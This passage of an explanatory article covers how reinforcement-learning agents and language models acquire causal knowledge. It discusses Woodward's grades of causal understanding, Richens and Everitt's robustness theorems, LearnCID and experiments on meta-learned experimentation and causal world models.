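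The third of Cifuentes's results makes the original theorem easier to apply. The ten-press bet looks simple, but written out as a list of alternatives it includes all 1,024 possible orders of successes and failures. Cifuentes uses goals with only two alternatives. For example, the researcher might ask the agent to choose between one press that fails and three presses in a row that work. If the lamps light 70% of the time, the chances are 30% and 34%, so the best policy goes for the three successes. If the researcher asks for four successes instead, their chance drops to 24%, and the agent prefers the single failure. The two choices show that

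p³ ≥ 1 − p and p⁴ ≤ 1 − p

which puts p between 68.2% and 72.4%. Two questions have located the probability to within a few points, at a depth of only 9. This assumes the agent is optimal and doesn't randomise. Cifuentes proved that similar goals also work for non-randomising agents with failure rates below 0.5, and that the error then shrinks roughly in proportion to log n / n, which is faster than the 1/√n of the original bound.

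### Separate mechanisms

A causal graph may still be useful to an agent that can unscrew bulbs, even though its transition function covers the bulbs too. The agent has to learn that function from experience, and the number of combinations doubles with each removable bulb. With 20 bulbs, there are over a million ways to leave some in and take others out.

Suppose a button powers two lamps, X and Z, and a sensor switches on a third lamp, Y, when it detects light from either. The agent has removed X's bulb alone and Z's bulb alone, but never both.

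| | X | Z | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button up, all bulbs in | Dark | Dark | Dark |
| Button down, all bulbs in | Lit | Lit | Lit |
| Button down, X's bulb out | Dark | Lit | Lit |
| Button down, Z's bulb out | Lit | Dark | Lit |
| Button down, both bulbs out | Dark | Dark | ? |

An agent that only looks up past results has no entry for the last row. It might guess that Y will light, since Y lit after each removal. An agent that knows the graph can work out that Y will stay dark. Only X and Z affect Y directly, and the first row shows that Y is dark when both are dark. The button was up in that row, but this doesn't matter because the button affects Y only through X and Z. If there were also a wire from the button to Y, the agent couldn't reuse the first row and would have to try the combination.

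This reasoning and the truncated factorisation formula both depend on *modularity*, the assumption that each variable has its own mechanism, which doesn't change when somebody intervenes on other variables. With modularity, an agent can learn 20 mechanisms for 20 lamps and combine them to predict the effects of interventions that nobody has tried. A neural network without separate mechanisms might also predict new combinations correctly, but its accuracy on combinations it has already seen doesn't guarantee this. Researchers have tested whether models with causal structure do better.

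Modularity can fail, as it does in a string of Christmas lights wired in series, where removing one bulb breaks the circuit and darkens all the others. An agent that unscrewed bulb X and saw bulb Y go dark might conclude that light from X triggers Y, when the two bulbs only share a circuit. *Interventionist Theories of Causation in Psychological Perspective* (Woodward, 2007) excludes such cases by requiring that an intervention on X may change Y only through X. Covering bulb X with a box would be a fairer test than removing it, because the current would still flow.

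Woodward defines a *direct cause* using combinations of interventions. X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a set of variables, if changing X would change Y while separate interventions hold all the other variables in the set fixed. His example is birth control pills, which can cause thrombosis but also prevent pregnancy, another cause of thrombosis. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of thrombosis is 1 in 1,000 for women who are neither pregnant nor on the pill, that the pill adds 2 in 1,000, and that pregnancy adds 4 in 1,000. If half the women would become pregnant without the pill and none with it, the average risk is 3 in 1,000 with or without the pill.

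An agent that could only choose whether to prescribe the pill would correctly learn that, on average, prescribing it makes no difference to thrombosis. It would be badly wrong if it applied this average to women who couldn't become pregnant anyway, since the pill triples their risk. An agent that knew the two mechanisms could work out the effect on these women without having prescribed the pill to any of them.

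### Woodward's grades of causal knowledge

Woodward's account belongs to a tradition that treats causes as ways of controlling their effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes the underlying idea as common sense: if C causes E, then changing C in the right way should be a way of changing E. A reinforcement learning agent learns precisely such relations between its actions and their results. But an agent can know that it lights the lamps by pressing the button and still know very little about causes in general. Woodward distinguishes three grades of causal knowledge:

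1. The agent grasps that its own actions regularly have certain effects.
2. It also grasps that the same relations hold when other agents act.
3. It grasps that they hold in nature too, when no agent is involved.

The higher grades let an agent learn from more kinds of evidence. At the first grade, an agent must press a button itself to learn what it does. At the second, it can also learn by watching somebody else press the button, and at the third, it can learn from events that are not actions, such as a storm or a burnt-out bulb. Woodward takes an example from the psychologists Michael Tomasello and Josep Call, who imagine an ape that sees the wind shake a branch and fruit fall. A person might then shake the branch or pull on a vine to get more fruit. Tomasello and Call thought that most primatologists would be astounded to see an ape do so if it had only ever watched the wind.

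Children seem to pass through similar stages. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (Yiu, Allen et al., 2025) describes experiments in which two-year-olds watched a toy car hit a block, after which a light came on. If a hand had pushed the car, the children pushed it into the block themselves when asked to make the light come on. If the car had moved on its own, they didn't, though they looked towards the light as if they expected it to come on. They had apparently learned to predict the light without seeing the car as a way to produce it. Children can usually make that inference from about age four.

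Woodward finds something "cause-like" in learning from the results of one's own actions. A creature that could only watch would not need to distinguish causes from reliable signs, because it could use either to make predictions. The distinction matters once the creature wants to change something. Yiu and colleagues report his view that classical reinforcement learning might count as a very specific and narrow form of causal learning. It is narrow because it usually concerns only the agent's own actions and the rewards that follow. They add that the agent's actions differ from ideal interventions, which nothing in the system causes. A real agent's actions depend on what it observes in the system, but Schulte and Poupart showed that it can account for this if it keeps track of those observations.

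Goddu and Gopnik, in *The development of human causal learning and reasoning*, likewise call reinforcement learning strictly first-personal. They compare a dog that barks at the door even when nobody is there to open it, as a model-free learner might, with a model-based one that barks only when someone is there. They suggest that model-based learning may be a step towards less personal forms of causal understanding.

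For model-based agents, "strictly first-personal" seems too strong. The probabilities in a transition function don't depend on how the present state came about. If one of the agent's actions is to wait, the function also covers what happens when the agent does nothing. Suppose such an agent has waited under a tree and seen that fruit falls when the branch is shaking, and has learned on a tree without fruit that pulling a vine shakes the branch. If its states record the shaking and the fruit separately, and it assumes that vines work the same way on both trees, it can combine these two facts, which a model-free agent wouldn't have, and plan to pull the vine. Tomasello and Call thought an ape couldn't do this.

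The plan could still fail, because the wind might loosen the fruit directly and the shaking branch might only be a sign of strong wind. If the agent's states don't include the wind, its records of waiting under the tree will look the same whether the wind or the shaking loosens the fruit, and it will have to pull the vine to find out.

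## What an agent must know to cope with changed environments

An agent that knows how the button and its two lamps are wired can adjust at once if a bulb burns out or somebody covers a sensor, but one that knows only the effects of pressing the button may have to start learning again. Richens and Everitt asked whether an agent could cope with all such changes without causal knowledge.

If an agent's choices stay close to the best possible under a large set of changes to its environment, those choices provably determine an approximate causal model of everything that affects its reward. Conversely, anybody with such a model can calculate near-best choices for the changed environments. Agents that pursue many goals in an unchanging environment need only the transition function.

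### Guessing whether a lamp is lit

Suppose somebody holds the button down while an agent in another room guesses whether lamp Y is lit. The agent earns one point for a correct guess and nothing for a wrong one. It can't see the lamps, but before each guess somebody tells it about any changes to them. The lamps have the first design, in which the button lights X 90% of the time and X then triggers Y 80% of the time.

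A researcher who doesn't know these figures can recover them from the agent's guesses by holding a lottery. With probability q, somebody lights X by hand, which is do(X = 1). Otherwise they remove Y's bulb, which is do(Y = 0). The agent knows q but not the outcome of the lottery. Y is lit with probability q × P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)), so the agent should guess "lit" once this exceeds one half. If it switches from "dark" to "lit" at q = 0.625, then

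P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 1 / (2 × 0.625) = 0.8

To find the switching point, Richens and Everitt's algorithm draws many values of q at random between 0 and 1. In this case the agent would guess "dark" for about 62.5% of them.

The researcher then repeats the procedure for do(X = 0), with X's bulb out. Y is now always dark, so adding a chance of do(Y = 0) would never change the agent's guess. The researcher therefore uses do(Y = 1) as the alternative, in which somebody lights Y by hand. The agent switches its guess at q = 0.5, which means Y never lights by itself when X is dark. The chance that Y is lit therefore depends on how X is set, so X affects Y.

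In the second design, the button lights Y on 72% of presses, Y always triggers X, and the extra wire lights X on about 64% of the presses that don't light Y. The guesses would be different for this design, although an agent that only pressed the button couldn't tell it from the first.

| | X triggers Y | Y triggers X |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that Y is lit after do(X = 1) | 80% | 72% |
| Value of q at which the guess switches | 0.625 | 0.694 |
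| Chance that Y is lit after do(X = 0) | 0% | 72% |
| Best guess after do(X = 0) | Dark | Lit |

The agent's guesses also contain information about X, although nobody asks the agent about X. Suppose that in the first design the researcher leaves both lamps alone with probability q and otherwise removes Y's bulb. The agent switches its guess when q is about 0.694, so Y must light on 72% of presses when both lamps are left alone. Since Y lights only after X does, and then 80% of the time, X must light on 0.72 / 0.8 = 90% of presses.

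The general proof works backwards in the same way. It starts with the variables that directly affect the reward, finds their parents and probabilities, then does the same for those parents. To check whether one variable directly affects another, the researcher fixes the remaining variables, except those on the route to the reward, and sees whether changing the first still affects the second.

If the agent can see X before it guesses, it also has to know how Y affects X in the second design. Suppose somebody either removes Y's bulb and leaves X alone, with probability q, or lights both lamps by hand. Without Y, the extra wire lights X 64% of the time, so an agent that sees X lit should guess that Y is dark once 0.64q exceeds 1 − q. The guess should therefore change at a q of about 0.61, and a researcher who observes where it changes can calculate the 64%.

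### What the theorem assumes

The changes in the theorem are *local interventions*. A local intervention replaces each value v of a variable with f(v), where the rule f takes no account of any other variable. In symbols,

P(V = v | parents of V, after the change) = Σ P(V = v′ | parents of V), summed over every v′ with f(v′) = v

Setting a variable to a fixed value is one example, since f can be a constant. Other examples are raising a temperature by two degrees and reversing a lamp so that it is dark whenever it would have been lit. The reversed lamp still depends on the button, whereas do(X = 1) removes that dependence.

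Richens and Everitt use local interventions because these make sense whatever the causal graph is. An instruction such as "make Y copy X" would create a loop if Y already affected X, so a researcher who used it would have to assume, before knowing the graph, that Y does not affect X.

A *mixed intervention* is one of several local interventions, picked at random with fixed probabilities, as in the lottery. Adding random noise to a variable is also a mixed intervention, because it shifts the variable by a random amount. By mixing enough local interventions, a researcher can produce any probability distribution over the environment's variables.

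According to the theorem, for almost all tasks, the best policies under every mixture of local interventions determine the causal graph and all the probabilities upstream of the reward. A variable is upstream if a chain of arrows leads from it to the reward, even if the chain passes through the agent's decision. The theorem applies to tasks with one decision and one reward, where each variable has finitely many values. The variables must include every common cause, though the agent doesn't have to observe every variable. The researcher has to know what the variables are and how the reward depends on them.

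Richens and Everitt also assume *domain dependence*, which means that no single policy is best for every probability distribution over the environment. If the agent earned a point for guessing "lit" whether or not the lamp was on, it could always say "lit" and cope perfectly with every change without knowing anything about the lamps.

"Almost all" has the same technical meaning as in the causal hierarchy theorem. Richens and Everitt describe an exception in which X affects only how widely Y varies around zero, and the reward is the agent's action plus Y. Changing X changes how much the reward varies but not its average, so an agent that maximises its average reward has no use for information about X. An effect of exactly zero on the average is a coincidence, but if X shifted the average only slightly, an agent could still ignore X and lose little reward.

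### Agents that make mistakes

A second theorem covers agents whose regret, the shortfall from the best possible reward, is at most δ under every change. In the lamp example, the two guesses earn qp and 1 − qp points on average, where p is P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)). An agent may make the worse guess whenever these averages differ by no more than δ. With p = 0.8 and δ = 0.05, it may switch guesses anywhere between q = 0.594 and q = 0.656, so the researcher's estimate of p will be between 76% and 84%. If δ falls to 0.01, the range narrows to between 79% and 81%. The error is thus roughly proportional to the regret, and Richens and Everitt proved that this holds in general when the regret is small.

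The graph also becomes less complete, because the procedure omits weak arrows. If lighting X raised the chance of Y only from 72% to 75%, a regret of 0.05 could hide the difference, and the researcher would have to leave out the arrow. The procedure still doesn't add false arrows.

A third theorem gives the converse, that a researcher with a causal model can calculate the best policy after any intervention in the model, even for a different reward. For example, the researcher who has recovered the first lamp design can work out that the lamps match on 82% of presses, and that lighting Y by hand raises this to 90%. If the model's probabilities are slightly wrong, the resulting regret is roughly proportional to the errors.

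Richens and Everitt suggest that this might explain how narrow training can produce broad competence. An agent that can predict only Y, but can do so after any change, already has the information needed for many other tasks. It may still be unable to do those tasks, because calculating a new policy from a causal model is a separate skill.

They tested the recovery procedure in 1,000 environments, each with two hidden on/off variables, X and Y, and an agent choosing between two actions. Either X affected Y or Y affected X, with the direction, probabilities and rewards set at random. They give the example of a doctor who can treat two diseases but can't observe them directly. The doctor decides whether to give pain relief, and changes this policy after a treatment has cured one of the diseases in the patient population. An onlooker who sees only the pain relief decisions could work out how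 the diseases are related.

In the simulation, the procedure found the correct direction in about 90% of environments when the agent's regret could be as high as 30% of the original difference in value between its two actions. Guessing would be right half the time. The errors in the estimated probabilities appeared to grow more slowly than the regret.

Richens and Everitt simulated these agents rather than training them. They calculated the better action in each environment and, if the worse one was within the permitted regret, chose between the two at random. The simulation therefore shows that a researcher can extract a fairly accurate graph from imperfect choices, but it provides no evidence about how often training produces agents that choose this well.

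### When actions change the environment

The guessing agent has no effect on the lamps. Richens and Everitt's theorems similarly require that the agent's decision affect the reward directly but not affect anything else the reward depends on. Labelling photographs meets this condition, but most reinforcement learning does not, because agents usually earn rewards by changing the state of their environment. Richens and Everitt expected that the restriction served mainly to simplify their proofs.

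Ceriscioli and Mohan removed the assumption of no mediation in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (2025). Mediation means that an action affects the reward by way of the environment, as when a factory robot earns its reward by moving and transforming products. Their algorithm, LearnCID, still uses switching points but accounts for the action's effects when calculating which choice is better. They first described it in a workshop paper, *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025).

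In *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, Ceriscioli and Mohan illustrate mediation with an agent that controls a lawn sprinkler. The agent knows the month, which affects the chance of rain. It receives a reward for wet grass and a penalty for using the sprinkler.

Suppose an agent earns 1 point if the grass is wet and loses 0.4 points for running the sprinkler. On a dry day, the sprinkler raises the chance of wet grass from 20% (there may be dew) to 100%. Rain always wets the grass. Running the sprinkler then adds 0.8 × P(dry) − 0.4 points on average, so the agent should run it when the chance of a dry day is above one half.

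The researcher sets the month to July, leaves the weather alone with probability q and otherwise makes it rain. If the agent starts running the sprinkler at q = 0.556, the chance of a dry day in July is 0.5 / 0.556, or 90%. If it starts at q = 0.833 in January, the chance of a dry day in January is 0.5 / 0.833, or 60%. The month therefore affects the rain, and the researcher has learned this by watching only the sprinkler.

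But the researcher had to know what the sprinkler does. If it raised the chance of wet grass on a dry day from 0% to 80% instead of from 20% to 100%, the agent's best choices would be the same after every change to the month, the rain or the wetness of the grass. Those choices depend only on the 80-point difference, so the agent can adapt perfectly to these changes without knowing which pair of probabilities is right.

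LearnCID takes this part of the causal model as given. The researcher must supply the probabilities for every variable that the action directly affects, along with those variables' other parents, and the algorithm recovers the rest. This is an important limit on what the result shows about reinforcement learning, where agents usually learn the direct effects of their actions first. An agent that has tried the sprinkler on dry days may well know both probabilities, but its ability to adapt doesn't prove that it does.

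Ceriscioli and Mohan demonstrate the algorithm in an environment where the agent's action affects a variable B, and the agent earns a point if its action matches another variable, A. The researcher doesn't know whether B affects A. With B set to 0, the switch comes at q = 5/7, which gives a 70% chance that A is 0. With B set to 1, that chance is 10%, so B must affect A.

In another demonstration, two agents share a goal, and one of them can see a variable Z before it acts. The researcher questions only the other agent and treats the fixed policy of the agent that sees Z as part of the environment. From the answers, the researcher learns that Z doesn't affect the variable that determines the agents' reward. With the complete model, the researcher can calculate the best policy for both agents, although only one was robust to begin with.

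For tasks with many steps, Ceriscioli and Mohan apply LearnCID to two consecutive steps and treat the earlier decision as part of the environment. If the transition probabilities never change, the same graph holds at every step, and the researcher can also recover the transition function. If they do change, two steps may not be representative. For example, two days in the rainy season would suggest that irrigation has no effect on the soil, because it is already soaked. The calculation also assumes that the later decision maximizes the reward at that step, but an agent that gives up some reward now to earn more later may choose differently.

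The algorithm would be very slow for a large environment. In the worst case, part of the work quadruples with each additional on/off variable, so 20 variables would take more than a trillion steps. In an interview in AIhub's *Causal models for decision systems* (2026), Ceriscioli said the algorithm mainly serves as part of a proof and that no version yet scales well enough for practical use.

### Knowing what has changed

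In both sets of theorems, the agent is told which intervention has taken place, or the probabilities in the lottery. Richens and Everitt compare this to a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment but must work out how it affects these patients' risks without experimenting on them. To do this well, the doctor must know how the treatment affects various diseases and how those diseases produce symptoms.

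Real agents often have to discover that their environment has changed. Richens and Everitt argue that this is harder than adapting to a change the agent is told about. An agent that can adapt without being told could also be told and ignore the information, so the harder task requires all the knowledge that the easier one does.

The logic is sound, but it applies only to agents that succeed at the harder task, and sometimes no agent can. If nobody tells the guessing agent about the changes, it cannot distinguish do(Y = 1) from do(Y = 0), so whatever it does, its regret will be at least half a point in one of the two cases. The theorem then doesn't apply to it, even if it knows the causal structure perfectly. An agent that isn't told about changes needs some other evidence of what has changed, such as a view of X or the results of its recent guesses.

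*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes how an agent could use such evidence. The agent starts with a causal model of the original environment and treats possible changes as interventions on that model. It assigns probabilities to combinations of the current state and the changes that may have occurred, and updates them as it makes observations. For example, a robot whose wheels keep slipping might come to believe that somebody has waxed the floor.

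For plans of limited length, the paper proves that the best achievable value is still a convex function of these probabilities, made up of flat pieces. Standard planning methods for partly hidden states rely on that shape, so they still work when the change is unknown. The agent is given its causal model at the start, so its success supports the claim that causal knowledge is enough for adaptation, not that it is necessary.

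### How many changes?

The theorem requires the agent to be highly adaptable. An on/off variable has four local interventions: leave it alone, reverse it, fix it on or fix it off. With 20 such variables there are 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, combinations of interventions, and the agent must cope with all of them and every mixture of them. The variables include hidden ones that may be impossible to change in practice.

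An agent that has to cope with fewer changes needs to know less. Suppose people sometimes remove Y's bulb, light Y by hand or reverse it, but never touch X. The best guesses are then the same in both lamp designs, so the agent only has to know that Y normally lights on 72% of presses. If people might also remove X's bulb, the agent has to know which lamp triggers the other.

Richens and Everitt accept that their set of changes is large, and expect that agents robust to a smaller set would still have to learn part of the causal model. The lamp example supports this expectation, but it also shows that the missing part may be as important as an arrow's direction. To apply the theorem to a real agent, we would need to know which changes the agent can handle. For example, a robot that copes with new lighting and floors may have learned nothing about a mechanism that has never varied.

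The theorem also doesn't cover changes to the agent's goal, the appearance of new variables, or selection effects, as when somebody shows the agent only the presses on which at least one lamp lit.

### Knowledge that an agent's behaviour reveals

Richens and Everitt write that an agent must have "learned" a causal model, but their proof is about the agent's policy. Given the agent's choices under all the changes, a researcher can answer any question they could answer using the causal model, because the choices and the model contain the same information about the variables upstream of the reward. The proof does not establish what happens inside the agent.

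A guessing machine could store a switching point for each kind of lottery. For do(X = 1) against do(Y = 0), it would store 0.625 and guess "lit" whenever q is higher. It would have no separate representation of X, Y or an arrow between them, and would never calculate the 80%. A researcher would still recover the correct graph from its guesses. Similarly, economists can work out a utility function from a person's consistent choices without supposing that the person calculates utilities.

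Such a list is short for two lamps, but 20 variables have too many combinations for a complete list to be practical, so a successful agent would need a more compact way to produce its answers. A causal model is an obvious candidate, since it needs only one mechanism per variable. But the theorem doesn't include this argument about compactness, and a network could compress the list in a way that doesn't correspond to separate mechanisms. To show that an agent uses a causal model, a researcher would have to find the relevant representation, alter it and check that the agent's choices change as the model predicts.

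The researcher also chooses the variables. If they describe the environment in terms of lamps, the procedure returns a graph of lamps, even if the agent's internal states correspond to something else, such as the total brightness of the room.

The procedure's output can still be useful when the agent is wrong. An agent that switches at q = 0.55 behaves as if Y follows X 91% of the time, although the true figure is 80%. Ceriscioli (2026), in *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents*, proposes studying such *causal beliefs* in their own right. They might reveal which parts of the environment an agent considers safe to manipulate, or which it should explore further during training. A suboptimal agent's choices may not fit any single causal model, so it would also help to know how consistent its beliefs are.

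### Must a good regulator be a model?

The idea that successful control requires a model is much older than this theorem. In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the paper *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. People often cite their *good regulator theorem* as proof that any good controller contains a model of what it controls.

According to Richens and Everitt, the theorem establishes only the weaker claim that, among the best possible regulators, there is one whose action is a deterministic function of the system's state. A perfect helmsman who always turns the rudder against the waves meets this description, because the waves determine the rudder's position. So does a regulator that always does the same thing, if that is best, though a constant response is hardly a model of the system in the usual sense.

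Richens and Everitt present their result as a more precise, causal version of the good regulator theorem. It specifies which graph and probabilities a researcher can recover, and how accurately, but it also requires stronger assumptions. A helmsman who steers perfectly in ordinary conditions needs only the right response to each wave. The new theorem would apply only to a helmsman who could also steer well after somebody had changed the wind, the currents or the way one affects the other, including when he couldn't see the waves and had to rely on a description of the change. It is much less surprising that this second helmsman would have to know how wind produces waves than that the first would.

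Both theorems also describe only how a controller's behaviour relates to its environment. Neither identifies a part of the controller that serves as the model.

### Whether training can supply the knowledge

A theorem about what a robust agent must know doesn't show that training will produce such an agent. Suppose an agent studies a million records of the lamps with the button down and nobody interfering, and the records fit both designs equally well. If somebody then removes X's bulb, the best guess is "dark" in one design and "lit" in the other, so no training method can guarantee good guesses from these records alone.

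The causal hierarchy theorem describes this kind of gap, and Richens and Everitt conclude from it that adapting a classifier to new conditions can involve a hidden causal discovery problem. If the training data and assumptions can't determine the direction of a causal arrow, and the best policy after some change depends on that direction, no algorithm can reliably find that policy.

Even incomplete data from a changed environment can help. Suppose the agent learns that somebody has been lighting Y by hand, and it receives new records of X but not of Y. If X now lights on every press instead of 90% of them, Y must affect X. If X still lights on 90%, the first design is right. If somebody removes X's bulb, the agent can then guess correctly, although it has never seen that happen.

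Richens and Everitt argue that training for reward across many environments gives agents an incentive to acquire a causal model, because they can't do well in all of them otherwise. They add that this incentive doesn't guarantee that simple reward training will succeed. The training environments may lack the necessary information, or the training method may fail to extract it. If an agent has practised with each bulb removed, we can't tell from its score on those same changes whether it has learned how the lamps are wired or has learned one response for each missing bulb.

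## Experiments on whether trained agents learn causal structure

To find out whether a trained agent knows how the lamps are wired, researchers can test it on tasks it wasn't trained on. They could remove both bulbs at once, or cover a sensor and see whether the agent changes only the predictions that depend on that sensor. They could also give it a new set of lamps and see whether it can work out the wiring.

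A good score on such a test isn't conclusive, because the agent may have found an easier way to get it than learning causal structure. Researchers therefore need to check whether the trained agent does better than an agent could by using correlations alone or by repeating whichever action worked best before.

### Training an agent to experiment

In *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*, Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues (2019) gave their agent a new causal graph in every episode. Memorising the effects of its actions in one episode did not help in the next, so the agent had to learn a general method for investigating graphs. This kind of training is called *meta-reinforcement learning*. The researchers used an ordinary model-free method to train the agent, a neural network with a memory of the current episode.

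Each graph had five variables, one of them hidden. Each possible arrow had a weight of 1, −1 or 0, where 0 meant no arrow, and each variable equalled the weighted sum of its parents plus a little noise. For four steps, the agent could set a variable to 5 and observe the other visible ones. The environment then set one visible variable to −5 and showed the agent which. The agent picked a variable and received its value as the reward. Picking at random gives an average reward of −1.25 and avoiding the variable at −5 gives 0, so to do better than 0 an agent needs to know something about how the variables are related.

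For the final test, Dasgupta and colleagues froze the network and used 408 graphs, none of which matched a training graph even after relabelling the variables. They compared the network with a calculation based on the exact correlations but not the directions of the arrows. Suppose A affects B with a weight of −1, and the environment sets B to −5. A low B usually occurs with a high A, so the calculation predicts that A will be about 2.5. But setting B doesn't affect A, which stays near 0.

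One version of the agent couldn't intervene and could only ask to see cases in which a chosen variable happened to equal 5. It still earned significantly more reward than the correlational calculation. Its advantage appeared only when the variable in the final question had parents, which is when observing a variable's value and setting it lead to different predictions.

This is surprising, since observations often can't determine which way an arrow points. But in these graphs all the noise is the same size, which provides a clue. If A affects B with a weight of 1, then B is about 5 when A is 5, but A is only about 2.5 when B is 5, since noise probably accounts for the rest. An agent trained on many such graphs could learn to infer the direction from this difference. It would then be assuming equal noise, as in its training, and could go wrong in a system where some variables are much noisier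 than others.

Agents that could intervene did slightly better overall than those that could only observe, though the difference might be due to chance. They did clearly better when the variable in the final question shared a hidden cause with another variable, as the theory of confounding predicts. In both versions, agents that chose what to look at did better than agents that looked at random.

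The intervening agents, however, could have succeeded without working out a causal graph. The effects in the main experiments were linear, so setting a variable to −5 had the opposite effect to setting it to 5. An agent could set each of the four visible variables once, remember the results and reverse the signs. The same method would give the observing agents the wrong, correlational answer, so their success is better evidence of causal inference, even though their data were less informative.

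In a third experiment, the agent's final task was to pick the variable that would have been highest on the previous step if the environment had set a different variable and all the noise had stayed the same. Agents trained on this task earned more than agents that faced fresh noise, but only when several variables had the same expected value and the noise determined which was highest. They had apparently inferred something about the noise on that previous step.

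Dasgupta and colleagues gave their agents actions such as "set variable 3", which most agents don't have. *Towards intervention-centric causal reasoning in learning agents* (Lansdell, 2020) applies the same training method, meta-learning, to a small room with three buttons, one of which opens a door. The agent first watches an object bounce around for 20 steps, sometimes hitting the right button. It then has 10 steps to open the door and reach it, too few to try every button. Lansdell reports that meta-learning works in this setting. The agent therefore chose its action using an event that no agent had produced, which Tomasello and Call doubted an ape could do. But the layout was always the same, so the agent may only have learned to go where the object was when the door opened.

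Lansdell also trained agents on a problem like the rain and the two rivers, using three lights. Either the first light triggers the second, which triggers the third, or the first triggers both of the others and the third is slower to respond. An agent that only watches the lights can't tell these two systems apart. Agents that could trigger the lights themselves learned to tell them apart within a few thousand trials, and so did agents that could see which lights somebody else had triggered.

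### Learning from records of experiments

Agents may not need to act during training to learn how to experiment. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, trained an agent only to imitate recorded experts. The expert began each episode knowing no more than the learner, unlike in the example of the prize and the frog, where imitation failed because the expert knew something that the records left out. This expert set each of five variables in turn, observed the results, and used them to raise a goal variable as far as possible.

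In the training records, variable D never affected variable E, even indirectly. In the test, the agent had to raise E, and D was the strongest influence on it. The agent could discover D's influence only from its own experiments, and it earned close to the best possible reward.

Lampinen and colleagues tested whether several shortcuts could explain this result. One was to repeat the action that had produced the highest value of the goal variable. Another was to choose the action that had changed the goal variable most, and to reverse it if the change was downwards, much like the mirror-image trick. Two more relied on correlations. The agent's choices matched the best policy significantly more often than they matched any of the shortcuts. Agents trained on linear systems could also handle non-linear ones.

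In a larger version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered in each episode. The agent learned to experiment only on those five, even in combinations that never appeared in training.

Follow-up experiments showed that the agent still had to intervene during the test, because just observing the new system wasn't enough. So the agent learned a procedure from the records and gained causal knowledge of each new system through its own actions. The procedure was quite simple. The expert always worked through the relevant variables in order, so the agent never had to decide which experiment would be most informative or whether it had done enough.

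### Does a causal graph improve a world model?

None of these agents had a causal graph built in. Other researchers build one into an agent's world model and test whether the model's predictions improve. Madapathi (2026), of the company ThinkingDBx, did this in *Outcome-Aware Agents*, using simulated systems of 10 or 20 variables. A planner uses a learned model to simulate each of six possible actions three steps ahead. It rejects any action that the model predicts will push a certain variable past a safety limit, and it can decline to act.

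The causal version learns a separate mechanism for each variable and a graph of which variables affect which, with a penalty for unnecessary arrows. Madapathi compared it with three standard kinds of model that don't separate the mechanisms. In training, random interventions set one variable at a time. Some test actions set two at once, like removing both bulbs after removing each alone. Separate mechanisms should help the model predict the effects of these combined actions.

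The table gives the results for the 10-variable systems. A score of 0 means no more safety violations than a planner given the true equations, and a score of 1 means as many as a planner that models its actions as having no effect.

| Model used by the planner | Setting one variable | Setting two variables |
|---|---|---|
| Causal model | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Causal model with no penalty on arrows | 0.30 | 0.27 |
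| Best model without separate mechanisms | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Causal model with learned latent variables | 0.68 | 0.73 |

The causal model recovered the true graph exactly in all 15 runs. For single-variable actions, its lead over the best rival could be chance, since it was safer in only 8 of the 15 paired runs. For the untried two-variable actions, it was safer in 13 of the 15. For these actions, a separate program supplied the rival with the rule that setting a variable fixes that variable's value. Without this rule, the rival scored 0.40.

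The second row suggests that the graph matters in addition to the separate mechanisms, because a model that kept every possible arrow was hardly better than the rival. However, with only 500 training steps instead of 10,000, the causal model hadn't removed any arrows but still did better than the others on two-variable actions. Separate mechanisms may help most when data are scarce, and the graph may help most once there are enough data to find it.

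The model in the last row had to form its own internal, or *latent*, variables from each observation and draw the graph over those. An action on the third observed variable changed the third latent variable, but training did nothing to make the two correspond. It got about eight arrows wrong on average in systems with 8 to 15 true arrows and was the worst of all the planners.

In the new paper, Madapathi withdrew an earlier claim that the causal model cut safety violations 36-fold compared with a Transformer. The earlier model had learned a graph with no arrows. Its 8 errors were the 8 true arrows it had missed, though the count had made the graph look nearly correct. The earlier test also used action values outside the range seen in training. With values inside that range, the Transformer's violation rate fell from 15.6% to 2.0%. The Transformer's main problem had been the unfamiliar values,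 and the test hadn't required either model to know about indirect effects.

The new results are more credible, but they come from systems that suit the causal model very well. All variables are visible, each effect takes one time step, and the planner is given the variable that each action sets. Even a model that started with the true graph scored 0.16 on two-variable actions, so most of the remaining errors came from inaccurate mechanisms.

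A model that works from images needs the right variables, either supplied or learned. Ding, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models*, trained latent variables to match the true state of a simulator, and added a causal graph over them to eight existing world models. In one test, three bodies attract one another by gravity. The researchers change a body's position or velocity, and the model has to pick the correct next image from a set of candidates. The causal module roughly doubled the average rate of correct picks, and in one case raised it from 11% to 41%. This supports Madapathi's explanation of the latent model's failure, but the training used the simulator's true state, which a robot in a kitchen would not have.

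More accurate graphs can also correlate with better predictions without causing them. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (Ghosh, 2026) trained 1,240 world models on records of several agents coordinating, for example by giving way to each other. In each set of records, random actions replaced some fraction of the experts' choices. Models with more accurate graphs made more accurate predictions, but only because random actions improved both. Among models trained with the same fraction of random actions, graph accuracy made no difference to prediction accuracy, and a model without a graph predicted just as well.

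Ghosh found exceptions when the model received only part of the state or had to predict outcomes in an unfamiliar layout. A graph helped in those cases, although a wrong graph was worse than none. This fits Madapathi's results, in which the graph helped most with actions that the training data didn't cover.

### Language models as experimenters

Language models learn mainly from text, and developers then train them further, often with reinforcement learning. Tests of these models show how well they can discover causes by acting, but not which part of their training produced that ability.

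Many of the tests adapt the *blicket detector*, a machine that developmental psychologists use with children. It lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are on it. Under some rules any one blicket is enough, and under others several must be on the machine together. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes work from 2025 in which language models reliably found the first kind of rule but failed on the second, a bias that adults share and young children don't.

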